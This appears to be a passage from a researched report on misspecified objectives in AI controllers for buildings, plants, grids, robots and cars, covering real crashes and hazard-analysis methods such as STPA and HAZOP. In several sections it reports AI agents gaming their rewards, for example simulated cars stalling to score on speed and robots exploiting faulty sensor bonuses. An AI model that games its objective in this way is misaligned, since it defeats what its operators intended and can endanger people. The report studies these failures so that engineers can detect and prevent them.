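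Designers can also catch the problem during development. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated road users that a tester can steer towards different driving styles. An early version scored well on the speed measure by stopping cars, and 76% of the steered agents stalled. The designers discovered this by separately checking physical plausibility, including how many cars had stopped. Their final model kept 95% of the speed recorded in real traffic.

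### Buildings

Heating controllers provide some of the clearest recent evidence, because their objectives are simple and ordinary errors are enough to study misspecification. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump. The objective added energy use to a weighted penalty for temperatures outside a comfort band. They tried twelve weights on each of three controllers, one using model predictive control (MPC) and two using reinforcement learning.

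At the lowest weights, the best-scoring policy was to leave the heating off. Over a two-week test, this produced 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort, compared with 59 under a conventional controller. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour, so the temperature averaged about 7 degrees outside the band over the two weeks.

All three controllers, including the one that didn't use reinforcement learning, left the heating off when the weight was low enough. At the largest weight in the range, their energy use differed by at most 2%. For this house, the choice of weight mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Yet Liebeskind and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 79 studies of heating and ventilation control that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

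A weight that works in one building may also fail in another. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes this problem for both reinforcement learning and MPC. Tuning the weight in a well-insulated office gives a designer little assurance that it will work in a draughty one.

*From Data to Valves* (2026) reports an error that designers removed from a heating and cooling controller intended for production use. Rewarding the controller for using less energy than a target would also reward it for keeping a valve closed while the room became uncomfortable. The designers therefore set that reward to zero and kept only the penalty for using too much energy.

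A low weight on comfort does not always cause problems. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) describes an agent that had no comfort violations, although its objective gave comfort a weight of 0.2, against 0.4 each for energy and carbon emissions. Its training data initially came from a sensible rule-based schedule, which may have helped. The objective also did not count temperature when the building was empty, so it would not have penalised indoor temperatures low enough to freeze the pipes at night.

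### Process plants and power grids

The Industrial Benchmark is a simulator that imitates common difficulties of industrial control, such as delayed effects and conflicting goals. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that its standard objective encourages inaction because it includes only energy consumption and wear. An objective that includes only the distance from the target instead encourages violent swings between extremes, because it does not penalize control effort. The team combined all three terms in one objective and tuned the weights.

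A better objective did not make training reliable. Gu and colleagues trained 50 agents with each of three algorithms, and with two of them the agents either succeeded or failed badly. One failed agent drove the output to 100 when the target was 70. That behaviour scored poorly under the objective, so the fault lay in the training. The most reliable solution was a conventional controller that used two settings found by the best agent. It scored −203, compared with −292 for the conventional controller on its own. The researchers work for Liveline Technologies, a company that applies AI to manufacturing, so they have a commercial interest in such hybrids.

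Published objectives for power grids vary in form. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the reward functions used to train agents that reconfigure a grid's connections. One deducts 200 points if the simulation reaches "game over", and otherwise scores the margins on power lines and penalises overloads. Another is a weighted sum of four terms, for operating costs, lines close to overload, spare line capacity and distance from a reference layout, with weights between 3 and 200. Both measure how heavily the lines are loaded, so they may often favour the same actions, while an objective that left out line loading could favour very different ones.

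Grid researchers also still set weights by hand. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) uses manual reward shaping to choose the coefficients, aiming to produce agents that respect the thermal limits of the lines. The design also restricts voltage settings to within 5% of the nominal value, so it does not rely on the weights alone.

### Robots and false rewards

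A system with a correct objective can still learn the wrong behavior if a faulty sensor supplies the score. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, planted such faults in three simulated robots. The fault in a four-legged robot, for example, imitated an overloaded motion sensor by adding a false bonus when the robot moved forward and hit the ground hard. Random movement rarely triggered the faults, but a standard learning algorithm found and exploited them.

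Opryshko and colleagues then screened each new experience before the robot learned from it. Their method predicts how the robot would behave with and without that experience, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lead to behavior that scores lower on the robot's current estimate of value. Over ten training runs per robot, robots trained this way performed about as well as robots trained on the true objective. The method needs some initial data free of reward hacking, which a plant can supply from its ordinary operating records. Most of the tests also used the simulator's exact physics to make the predictions, and a plant cannot supply an exact model of itself.

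The study with the most runs is less informative about industry. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, its detectors caught about 82% of the reward hacking, and about 22% of their alarms were false. The environments were video games, grid puzzles, simple simulated robots and three tasks built to provoke reward hacking. Some of the detectors also compare the proxy with the true objective, which a plant operator could seldom measure.

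### From the simulator to the plant

Some failures in simulation would not carry over to a plant in the same form. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases, separates flawed rewards from glitches in the training environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. An agent that exploits a flawed reward can do the same on real equipment, but one that depends on a physics glitch will not find it in the plant, and its behaviour there is hard to predict.

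When developers replace a hand-built simulator with a model learned from plant data, an AI system can exploit errors in that model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that every case of this can be restated as a case of reward hacking, but that not every case of reward hacking can be restated as exploitation of model errors. Making the model more accurate therefore does not correct an error in the objective.

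Published research objectives are also a poor sample of those used in industry. Researchers often want a system that learns quickly, and they will not use it to carry passengers. A company selling a product has more reason to review its objective, and its controller normally works alongside alarms, operators and automatic shutdowns that most of these simulations leave out. Failure rates from research may therefore overstate the danger in industry. But companies rarely publish their objectives, so outsiders cannot apply the eight checks to them.

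A simulated test can also miss a danger because the researchers' "true" objective is incomplete. Pan and colleagues graded the highway agents on commute time and smooth driving, with no term for collisions, even though a car stopped on a ramp is a collision hazard for the driver behind it.

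## What do accidents and industrial deployments show?

Accident investigators work backwards from an injury and, unlike researchers who plant an error in a simulator, don't know in advance what was wrong with the objective. They rarely find an objective written down, but they can often recover a requirement, such as a rule about when a car may brake hard, and a requirement can be wrong in the same ways. For each accident, it helps to ask whether the machine behaved as its designers had specified, and whether better sensing alone would have prevented the harm.

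The best-documented accidents involve cars, because public agencies investigate road deaths in detail. Far less has been published about learned controllers in chemical plants, and much of it comes from the company that sells them.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, supervised by one operator at the wheel. The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip, and investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car.

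| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software reclassifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay still |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It reclassifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It finds a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second |
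| 0.2 | 41 mph | An alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Two more design choices affected the last 1.2 seconds. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but received no alert when that second began. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

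After the one-second wait, the car would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

NTSB's speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules raised the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes. If the braking could build up only at the permitted 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph. The limit that kept the ride smooth therefore raised the impact speed more than the one-second wait did.

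Viewed as an objective, Uber's rules accounted for needless braking but omitted a term for the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed.

Two other defences were missing. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was on, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The operator was streaming a television show and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

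With accurate perception, the car would have had more than five seconds to slow down gently, and the suppression rule would never have applied. The rule worsened an emergency that another specification error, the failure to plan for jaywalkers, had helped create. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassification and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

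### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

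Cruise (2024) gave California's utilities regulator two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. After a collision, the car's software chose a response based on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before this impact, the car's lidar (laser sensors) had a clear view only of the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept this as a place to stop.

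Cruise intended its cars to respond to many collisions by pulling over, which its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption. The industry calls the intended end state of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the term refers only to a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option. Being out of traffic is a good proxy for safety when a car has broken down, but not when a person is underneath it.

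Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from Cruise's remote staff, who had no time to assess the situation. The car stopped after 20 feet only because the woman's body caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent and Koopman also disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian only by commanding the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was about when she landed in its lane. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman uses the same figure to argue that an immediate response would have avoided her, which matters because the industry promotes its cars' fast reactions.

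The car was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision. But the planning software's scope was too narrow, because it considered only whether either of them would get in the car's own way.

As in Tempe, accurate perception would have prevented the worst of the harm, because the car would have stayed where it was. The requirement was also flawed, because it let the car act immediately on a doubtful diagnosis. Cruise fixed the problem by updating the subsystem that detects collisions and selects the response, but did not specify which function it had changed.

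Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so the company could have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions. Experience on the road would therefore probably not have exposed the problem in advance.

### Ford's cruise control and stationary cars

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a requirement that kept a car from slowing down for certain obstacles. The report covers two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that killed three people. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

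Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never registered as moving. The company was concerned that the sensors would mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and that sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Yet drivers could use the hands-free mode at up to 80 mph. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph threshold. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the same design choice but puts the threshold at 62 mph.

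Whether such a rule is reasonable depends on how good the sensors are. Let $p$ be the probability that a detected object is a real hazard, $H$ the harm that braking would prevent if it is, and $c$ the harm that braking would cause if it is not. Braking is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)c$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and its sensors wrongly flag 1% of the signs and bridges. That makes 100 false alarms for each real one. If braking saves a life in half of the real cases and causes a death in one false alarm in a thousand, braking at every alarm saves 0.5 lives for every 0.1 deaths it causes. If the sensors wrongly flag 10% of the signs and bridges, braking at every alarm causes twice as many deaths as it prevents.

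Ford argues that false detections become more likely at long range, and therefore at high speed. That may be true, but a rule that ignores every stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph effectively sets $H$ to zero for the cruise control at those speeds. Drivers and manufacturers also notice the two kinds of error unequally. Even with the better sensors, drivers would experience 100 needless stops for every useful one, and many would complain. A company that tuned its system to reduce complaints could easily choose a threshold that leads to deaths.

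The cars also had a separate emergency braking system without that speed limit for stationary vehicles. But it needed high confidence from both the camera and the radar, and Ford told NTSB that it would not expect the system to activate in conditions like these.

The NTSB attributed both crashes primarily to the drivers. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB listed the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor. It criticised Ford for letting the system run at excessive speed in the Philadelphia crash.

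The system for keeping drivers attentive also relied on a proxy, the direction of the driver's gaze. It issued an alert after the driver looked away for five continuous seconds, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. It could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in the driver's view of the road.

### Learned controllers in working plants

Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, sells controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a chemical plant belonging to ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber. Experienced staff had previously set the column's valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage the task. The controller ran for 35 days in early 2022, then resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in all. ENEOS Materials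 formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) describes this as the first time in the world that reinforcement learning was formally adopted to control a plant directly.

Yokogawa's announcement gives the controller's aims but not its reward function. The controller had to maintain product quality, keep the liquid in the column at an appropriate level and use as much waste heat as possible. The company reports 40% less steam use than under manual control, and no problems while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year. Yokogawa developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor there, called the design of the reward function the key to the method. By contrast, outsiders can examine the published objectives of an experimental sepsis treatment system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

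In 2025, several of Yokogawa's agents took over acid gas removal at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses an amine solvent to remove carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, then regenerates the solvent with steam. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use. These are also the company's own figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when it published them.

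The savings could have come from cutting waste or from cutting a safety margin, so they do not show whether the objective is a good one. At Fadhili, using less solvent and steam might leave less spare capacity to handle a sudden rise in hydrogen sulphide in the incoming gas, although a controller that responds faster than a person might not need that capacity. To find out, an outsider would need to know how close the process came to its alarm limits before and after the change, and how often the automatic shutdowns activated. Yokogawa did not publish either figure.

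Yokogawa also says little about the safeguards. It trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's main control system so that they could rely on the existing safety functions, which at a gas plant normally include automatic shutdowns. It does not say how far the agents may move each valve or who can override them. Operators evidently still can, because Yokogawa reports a large decrease in manual intervention, not an end to it.

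A year without problems is evidence that the ENEOS controller can handle ordinary changes in weather and plant condition, but weak evidence about rare events. Even the invented reactor at setting B would probably get through a one-year trial without an excursion.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for the Norwegian energy company Equinor, find that energy companies introducing AI focus strongly on information security and civil rights but pay little systematic attention to fires, explosions and large spills. They list a poor choice of reward function as a technical risk, and a mismatch between a company's goals and its AI's objectives as an organisational one. They add that plants have plenty of data from normal operation but little from incidents, which makes abnormal events harder for a model to detect.

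They propose assessing AI as part of a plant's safety barriers, the equipment and human tasks that prevent an accident or limit its effects. An AI system might shut down equipment itself, monitor the condition of other barriers, or help operators diagnose a fault. An optimising controller like Yokogawa's fits none of these roles well. It runs the process that the barriers protect, and a bad objective could make the barriers necessary more often. An assessment based on these roles could therefore miss the hazard unless engineers also counted the extra demands on the barriers.

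Ringstad and colleagues also warn against relying on human oversight as the final barrier. The car crashes in Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia support this warning. In each case, the design depended on a person to handle what the automation could not, and that person was looking elsewhere.

### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

We cannot calculate the rate of accidents caused by wrong objectives, because neither the number of such accidents nor the total hours or miles that AI controllers have operated is available.

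The count is incomplete even for cars, where companies must report incidents. The NTSB found that Ford's data transmission system did not send direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information. It concluded that the regulator's data is "likely not comprehensive". Cruise's senior managers knew by the morning after the San Francisco collision that the car had dragged the woman, but their staff did not point this out when they briefed regulators that day. The staff relied on a video to show it, and connection problems probably kept regulators from seeing the video clearly in three of the meetings.

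Near misses are harder still to count. When NHTSA investigated Ford's driver-assistance systems, it identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that involved no crash. A recurring complaint in those reports was that the cruise control had not reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle, so the driver or the emergency system had to brake hard. NHTSA found many of these reports only because it ordered Ford to provide its records. A plant operator who takes over from an AI controller just in time may leave no public record.

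Investigations also seldom reveal what a system was optimising. In Exponent's published analysis of the Cruise collision, much of the description of how the car planned its route and ranked collisions is redacted. The NTSB published Uber's braking thresholds, which are unusually informative, but not the reasoning behind them.

Even with full access, investigators would have to decide what counts as a wrong objective, and the answer depends on which change they imagine.

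| Harm | With accurate perception | With a different requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Tempe | Probably avoided by gentle braking | Less severe if the car had braked hard at once |
| Dragging in San Francisco | Avoided, because the car would have stayed still | Probably avoided if the car had needed approval to move |
| Deaths in San Antonio and Philadelphia | Cruise control would still have ignored the stopped cars, but emergency braking might have acted | Uncertain, because the sensors might not have recognised the cars in time |

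An analyst could equally well classify the San Francisco case as a perception error or a wrong requirement. The Ford rule looks most like a wrong requirement, but Ford adopted it to compensate for weak sensors, and the NTSB put most of the blame on the drivers.

Yokogawa has also not published how long its controllers have run across all sites, or how many trials customers abandoned. Cases become public for different reasons in each industry. Road investigators publish reports after fatal crashes, while automation companies issue press releases about successful projects. Comparing the two would make learned controllers look safer in plants than in cars, whether or not they are.

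## How can engineers find these hazards before deployment?

Accident records contain too little information about AI controllers for engineers to tell which objectives are dangerous, so they have to look for hazards before a plant starts up. They use hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. The National Academies list it as the first step of a functional safety assessment. The later steps depend on it because engineers can't design a safeguard against a hazard they haven't noticed.

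*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that industry uses more than 100 safety analysis techniques, but analysts use only a few of them regularly. Four of the best known differ in how likely they are to expose a wrong objective.

### Four methods

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components, the ways each could fail, and the effect of each failure on the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplies the scores to get a priority between 1 and 125. For the reactor example, the list would include a sticking pressure gauge, a jammed valve and a controller that stops sending commands. It would probably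 not include a controller that picks setting B because B earns more, since that controller is doing what its specification requires.

A careful team could still catch the problem, because it has to write down each component's function before listing failures. Picking B counts as a failure if the function is "earn as much as possible without exceeding the tolerable rupture rate", but not if it is just "maximise earnings". But a team that included the rupture limit in the function would already have noticed that the objective omits it.

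Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. Analysts start from an unwanted event and work down to its causes, joining them with logical ANDs and ORs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes the result as a diagram of how component failures lead to system failures. In the reactor, a rupture requires an excursion AND a failed shutdown, so the yearly rupture rates are

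$$0.02 \times 0.005 = 0.0001 \text{ at setting A} \qquad 0.4 \times 0.005 = 0.002 \text{ at setting B}$$

The tolerable rate is 0.0005, so a fault tree can show that B is unacceptable, but only if analysts enter B's excursion rate. If they took the rate from years of human operation at setting A, they would enter 0.02 and conclude that the plant was five times safer than it needed to be. They would list pump failures, blocked valves and operator errors as causes of an excursion, but they might omit the controller's preference for B because nothing has failed when the controller chooses B.

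The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists goes through a plant one part at a time, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For each combination, the team asks what could cause the deviation and what would follow from it. "More pressure" would lead them to excursions, and somebody might suggest the controller as a cause. However, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) explains that HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. Choosing B is not a deviation if the design intent is to maximise earnings.

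Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as a result of inadequate control. Analysts ask which commands would be dangerous, and under what conditions, before they ask whether anything is broken. The analysis therefore covers controllers that work as designed.

A driver-assistance example shows how much the starting point of a hazard analysis matters. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm analysed a hands-off driving feature in two ways (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). They first looked for malfunctions, and considered the feature switching on when it should not. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, they gave this malfunction the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures.

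Abbaspour and colleagues then looked for hazards that can arise without a malfunction. The perception software could wrongly judge a road to be suitable, so that the driver let go of the wheel while the car still needed steering. They judged that this could cause severe injuries, and they assumed that the remaining risk was too high instead of measuring it. The error was in perception, not in an objective, but a search for malfunctions could also miss a controller with a wrong objective.

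### STPA on the reactor

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI systems. Its guideline has four steps: identify the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and work out why each might happen. The analysis below applies these steps to the reactor example.

A loss is any outcome that damages or takes away something the people involved value. For the reactor, the losses are injury or death, destruction of the vessel, and lost production. Lost production is included because omitting it would hide the conflict between earnings and safety.

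The hazard is a pressure so high that the vessel will rupture if the shutdown fails, which is what happens in an excursion. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that prevents it, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes. Here, the pressure must stay below the level at which the shutdown has to act. No real plant can guarantee this, so the tolerable rupture rate determines how often the pressure may exceed that level:

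$$\frac{0.0005}{0.005} = 0.1 \text{ excursions a year}$$

Analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers in order of authority, with commands going down and feedback coming up. A controller can be a person, a team or a machine.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant managers | Control engineers | Production targets, risk limits | Earnings, accident reports |
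| Control engineers | AI controller | Objective, permitted settings | The controller's yearly score |
| AI controller | Reactor | Setting A or B | Pressure, temperature, output |
| Automatic shutdown | Reactor | Stop | Pressure |

Each controller has a control algorithm, which determines its decisions, and a process model, which represents what it controls. Rismani and colleagues place the reward model of a reinforcement learning system in the control algorithm. Analysts who ask why a controller might give a bad command therefore have to consider its objective.

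The diagram should also include the engineers, so that the analysis treats setting the penalty for excursions as a command that can be unsafe, rather than taking the objective as fixed. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that existing versions of STPA neglected this part of the system, and they extended the control loops to cover how developers build a model from data.

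**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and analysts check each command against all four.

| Kind | AI controller | Control engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Does not return to A when a cooling pump slows | Set no penalty for excursions |
| Given when unsafe | Selects B for routine production | Set a penalty of €1 million |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Selects B before the cooling water reaches full flow | Permit a new setting before anyone has estimated its excursion rate |
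| Applied too long or stopped too soon | Stays at B after the feedstock changes | Keep a penalty of €5 million after earnings rise by a quarter |

**Loss scenarios.** Analysts then look for reasons each unsafe action might occur. The AI controller might select B for routine production because a gauge reads low (a feedback problem), because it trained in a simulator that underestimated excursions at B (a problem with its process model), or because its objective favours B (a problem with its control algorithm).

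With a penalty of €1 million, B scores €9.2 million a year and A scores €7.98 million, so the controller selects B. The vessel then has 0.4 excursions and 0.002 ruptures a year, four times the tolerable rate, although every component works.

Suppose the engineers chose €1 million because the accounts show that an automatic shutdown costs about that much in lost product and restarting. The figure is right for the 199 excursions in 200 in which the shutdown works, but it omits the cost of the one in which the vessel ruptures. The engineers also lack the feedback that would reveal the mistake. They see the yearly score, and in a year without an excursion, B scores €9.6 million and looks like a success.

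This scenario leads to a safety requirement:

> The AI controller must not use any setting or combination of settings expected to cause more than 0.1 excursions a year, however much it earns.

Raising the penalty above €4.2 million would also make the controller choose A today, but it could return to B if the product's price rose. The requirement applies at any price. Engineers can't check compliance by counting excursions, because the permitted rate is one every ten years. They would need to track something they can measure more often, such as how close the pressure comes to the shutdown level.

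The analysis found a wrong penalty, which is unsurprising because the example was built around one. The analysts used STPA to decide where to look, but it did not supply the arithmetic. A hurried team could have blamed the gauge and ended the analysis without finding the wrong penalty.

With help from two STPA specialists, Rismani and colleagues applied the method to a research-stage reinforcement learning system for insulin pumps. They found 17 unsafe control actions and seven loss scenarios, one of which was "improper design of the reward function". In a separate analysis of the design process, they treated the developer as a controller whose commands include the reward function. They suggested that a badly specified reward might favour short-term drops in glucose over the patient's long-term health.

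They did not test whether the pump's actual reward function had this fault. "Improper design" could describe almost any error in an objective, so someone still has to work out what the function would reward. Pan et al. and Laidlaw et al. did this in simulated insulin experiments by training agents on flawed objectives.

### Guide words for an objective

Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapted HAZOP to machine learning by applying it to the development process as well as to the finished system. They redefined some guide words, so that "less", for example, meant too little data instead of too little water. In their example, an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock, the parts to examine included data collection, labelling and the choice of training settings.

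A team could examine an objective in the same way, by applying guide words to each of its terms. The table below illustrates this with the reactor's objective, which is yearly earnings minus a penalty for each excursion.

| Guide word | Deviation in the objective | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | There is no penalty for excursions | The controller picks B |
| Less | The penalty is €1 million | The controller picks B |
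| More | Earnings rise by a quarter, with a penalty of €5 million | The controller switches from A to B |
| Part of | Only excursions longer than a minute count | Many short excursions |
| As well as | Earnings include a bonus for uninterrupted running | The controller delays a needed stop |
| Other than | Average pressure replaces the number of excursions | Brief, high peaks in pressure |
| Late | A discount factor shrinks penalties that arrive later | The controller takes early profit and accepts later excursions |
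| Reverse | Somebody enters the penalty with the wrong sign | The controller seeks excursions |

Four of the guide words correspond to the four kinds of gap in an objective: "no" to an omitted term, "less" to a wrong weight, "part of" to a narrow scope and "other than" to a wrong measure. "Late" and "reverse" help engineers find two other faults, a badly chosen discount factor and a simple coding error, which a team that looked only for the four gaps might miss.

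A team that applies guide words only to the terms in the formula will have trouble finding a missing term. If the objective omits toxic emissions, for example, there is no emissions term to combine with the guide word "no". Starting from the list of losses in STPA would help, because the team could then ask which term in the objective represents each loss.

The number of questions also grows quickly. Eight guide words give 16 questions for an objective with two terms and 80 for one with ten, not counting questions about errors that occur together. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this kind of combinatorial explosion in HAZOP when teams consider too many deviations or too much detail.

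### RL-STPA and the delivery drone

In STPA, analysts must normally identify each control action and the conditions in which it would be unsafe. This is difficult with a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, because nobody can point to the part responsible for avoiding a tree. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such networks in three ways.

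Analysts first split the mission into phases. The system still trains on the whole mission with a single reward function, but analysts test it separately in each phase and can score it on the part of the reward that matters then. They can find the phases by dividing the mission in time, by grouping situations in which the network behaves similarly, or by asking experts.

Engineers then disturb the system and see when it fails. The proposed tests add noise to the sensors, block up to half the field of view, delay the motors, and vary wind and fog. RL-STPA uses these experiments to find loss scenarios, instead of reasoning about the control diagram as conventional STPA does.

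Finally, they change the reward function or the training programme to address the hazards they find, and repeat the analysis until the system meets its safety criteria.

They demonstrated the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. After the drone had trained for 20 million steps, they divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. They identified four unsafe control actions, one of each kind: failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when there was none, reacting too late, and reacting too weakly.

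| Wind | Success rate past a single tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most of the failures to avoidance that was too weak, although the drone also sometimes overreacted in wind.

The easiest test produced the finding most relevant to a wrong objective. The drone got past a single tree in still air in all 20 runs, yet it broke the minimum separation. The success rate was still 100%, because success meant reaching the other side. Senczyszyn and colleagues changed the reward function to penalise flying too close. The failures in wind came instead from the drone's having too little experience of wind, so the researchers added 3 million training steps at each wind level.

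They did not report how the retrained drone performed, so the case shows that the method can find problems but not that it can fix them. Adding a penalty after each bad result also resembles the trial-and-error design that Knox and colleagues listed as a warning sign, and could produce an objective that fits only the disturbances the team tested.

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the original drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles of the kind it had trained on. But it failed in 5% of the runs at that wind speed, which would be unacceptable in most industrial uses. The number of runs was also small. Even after 20 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

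According to the RL-STPA paper, the method cannot give formal guarantees for neural networks in general. Its tests may miss rare cases, and they reveal correlations between conditions and failures without fully explaining those correlations. The results also depend on the simulator's accuracy.

### A checklist from the power industry

Engineers can also start from a list of known problems. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, lists 24 "AI hazards" compiled from the literature. The term here means root causes, such as mislabelled training data, rather than dangerous states of a plant. At each stage of development, a team picks the hazards that apply, decides how to measure each one and what level is acceptable, reduces those that are too high, and documents its reasons.

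Two entries on the list come close to describing a misspecified objective. "Inadequate planning of performance requirements" covers measures of performance that don't reflect what the system is for, and "poor model design choices" could include a badly chosen loss function. Schnitzer and colleagues class both as procedural, meaning that they can't be readily measured. They suggest that developers write down the reasons for each choice and have a second person review them.

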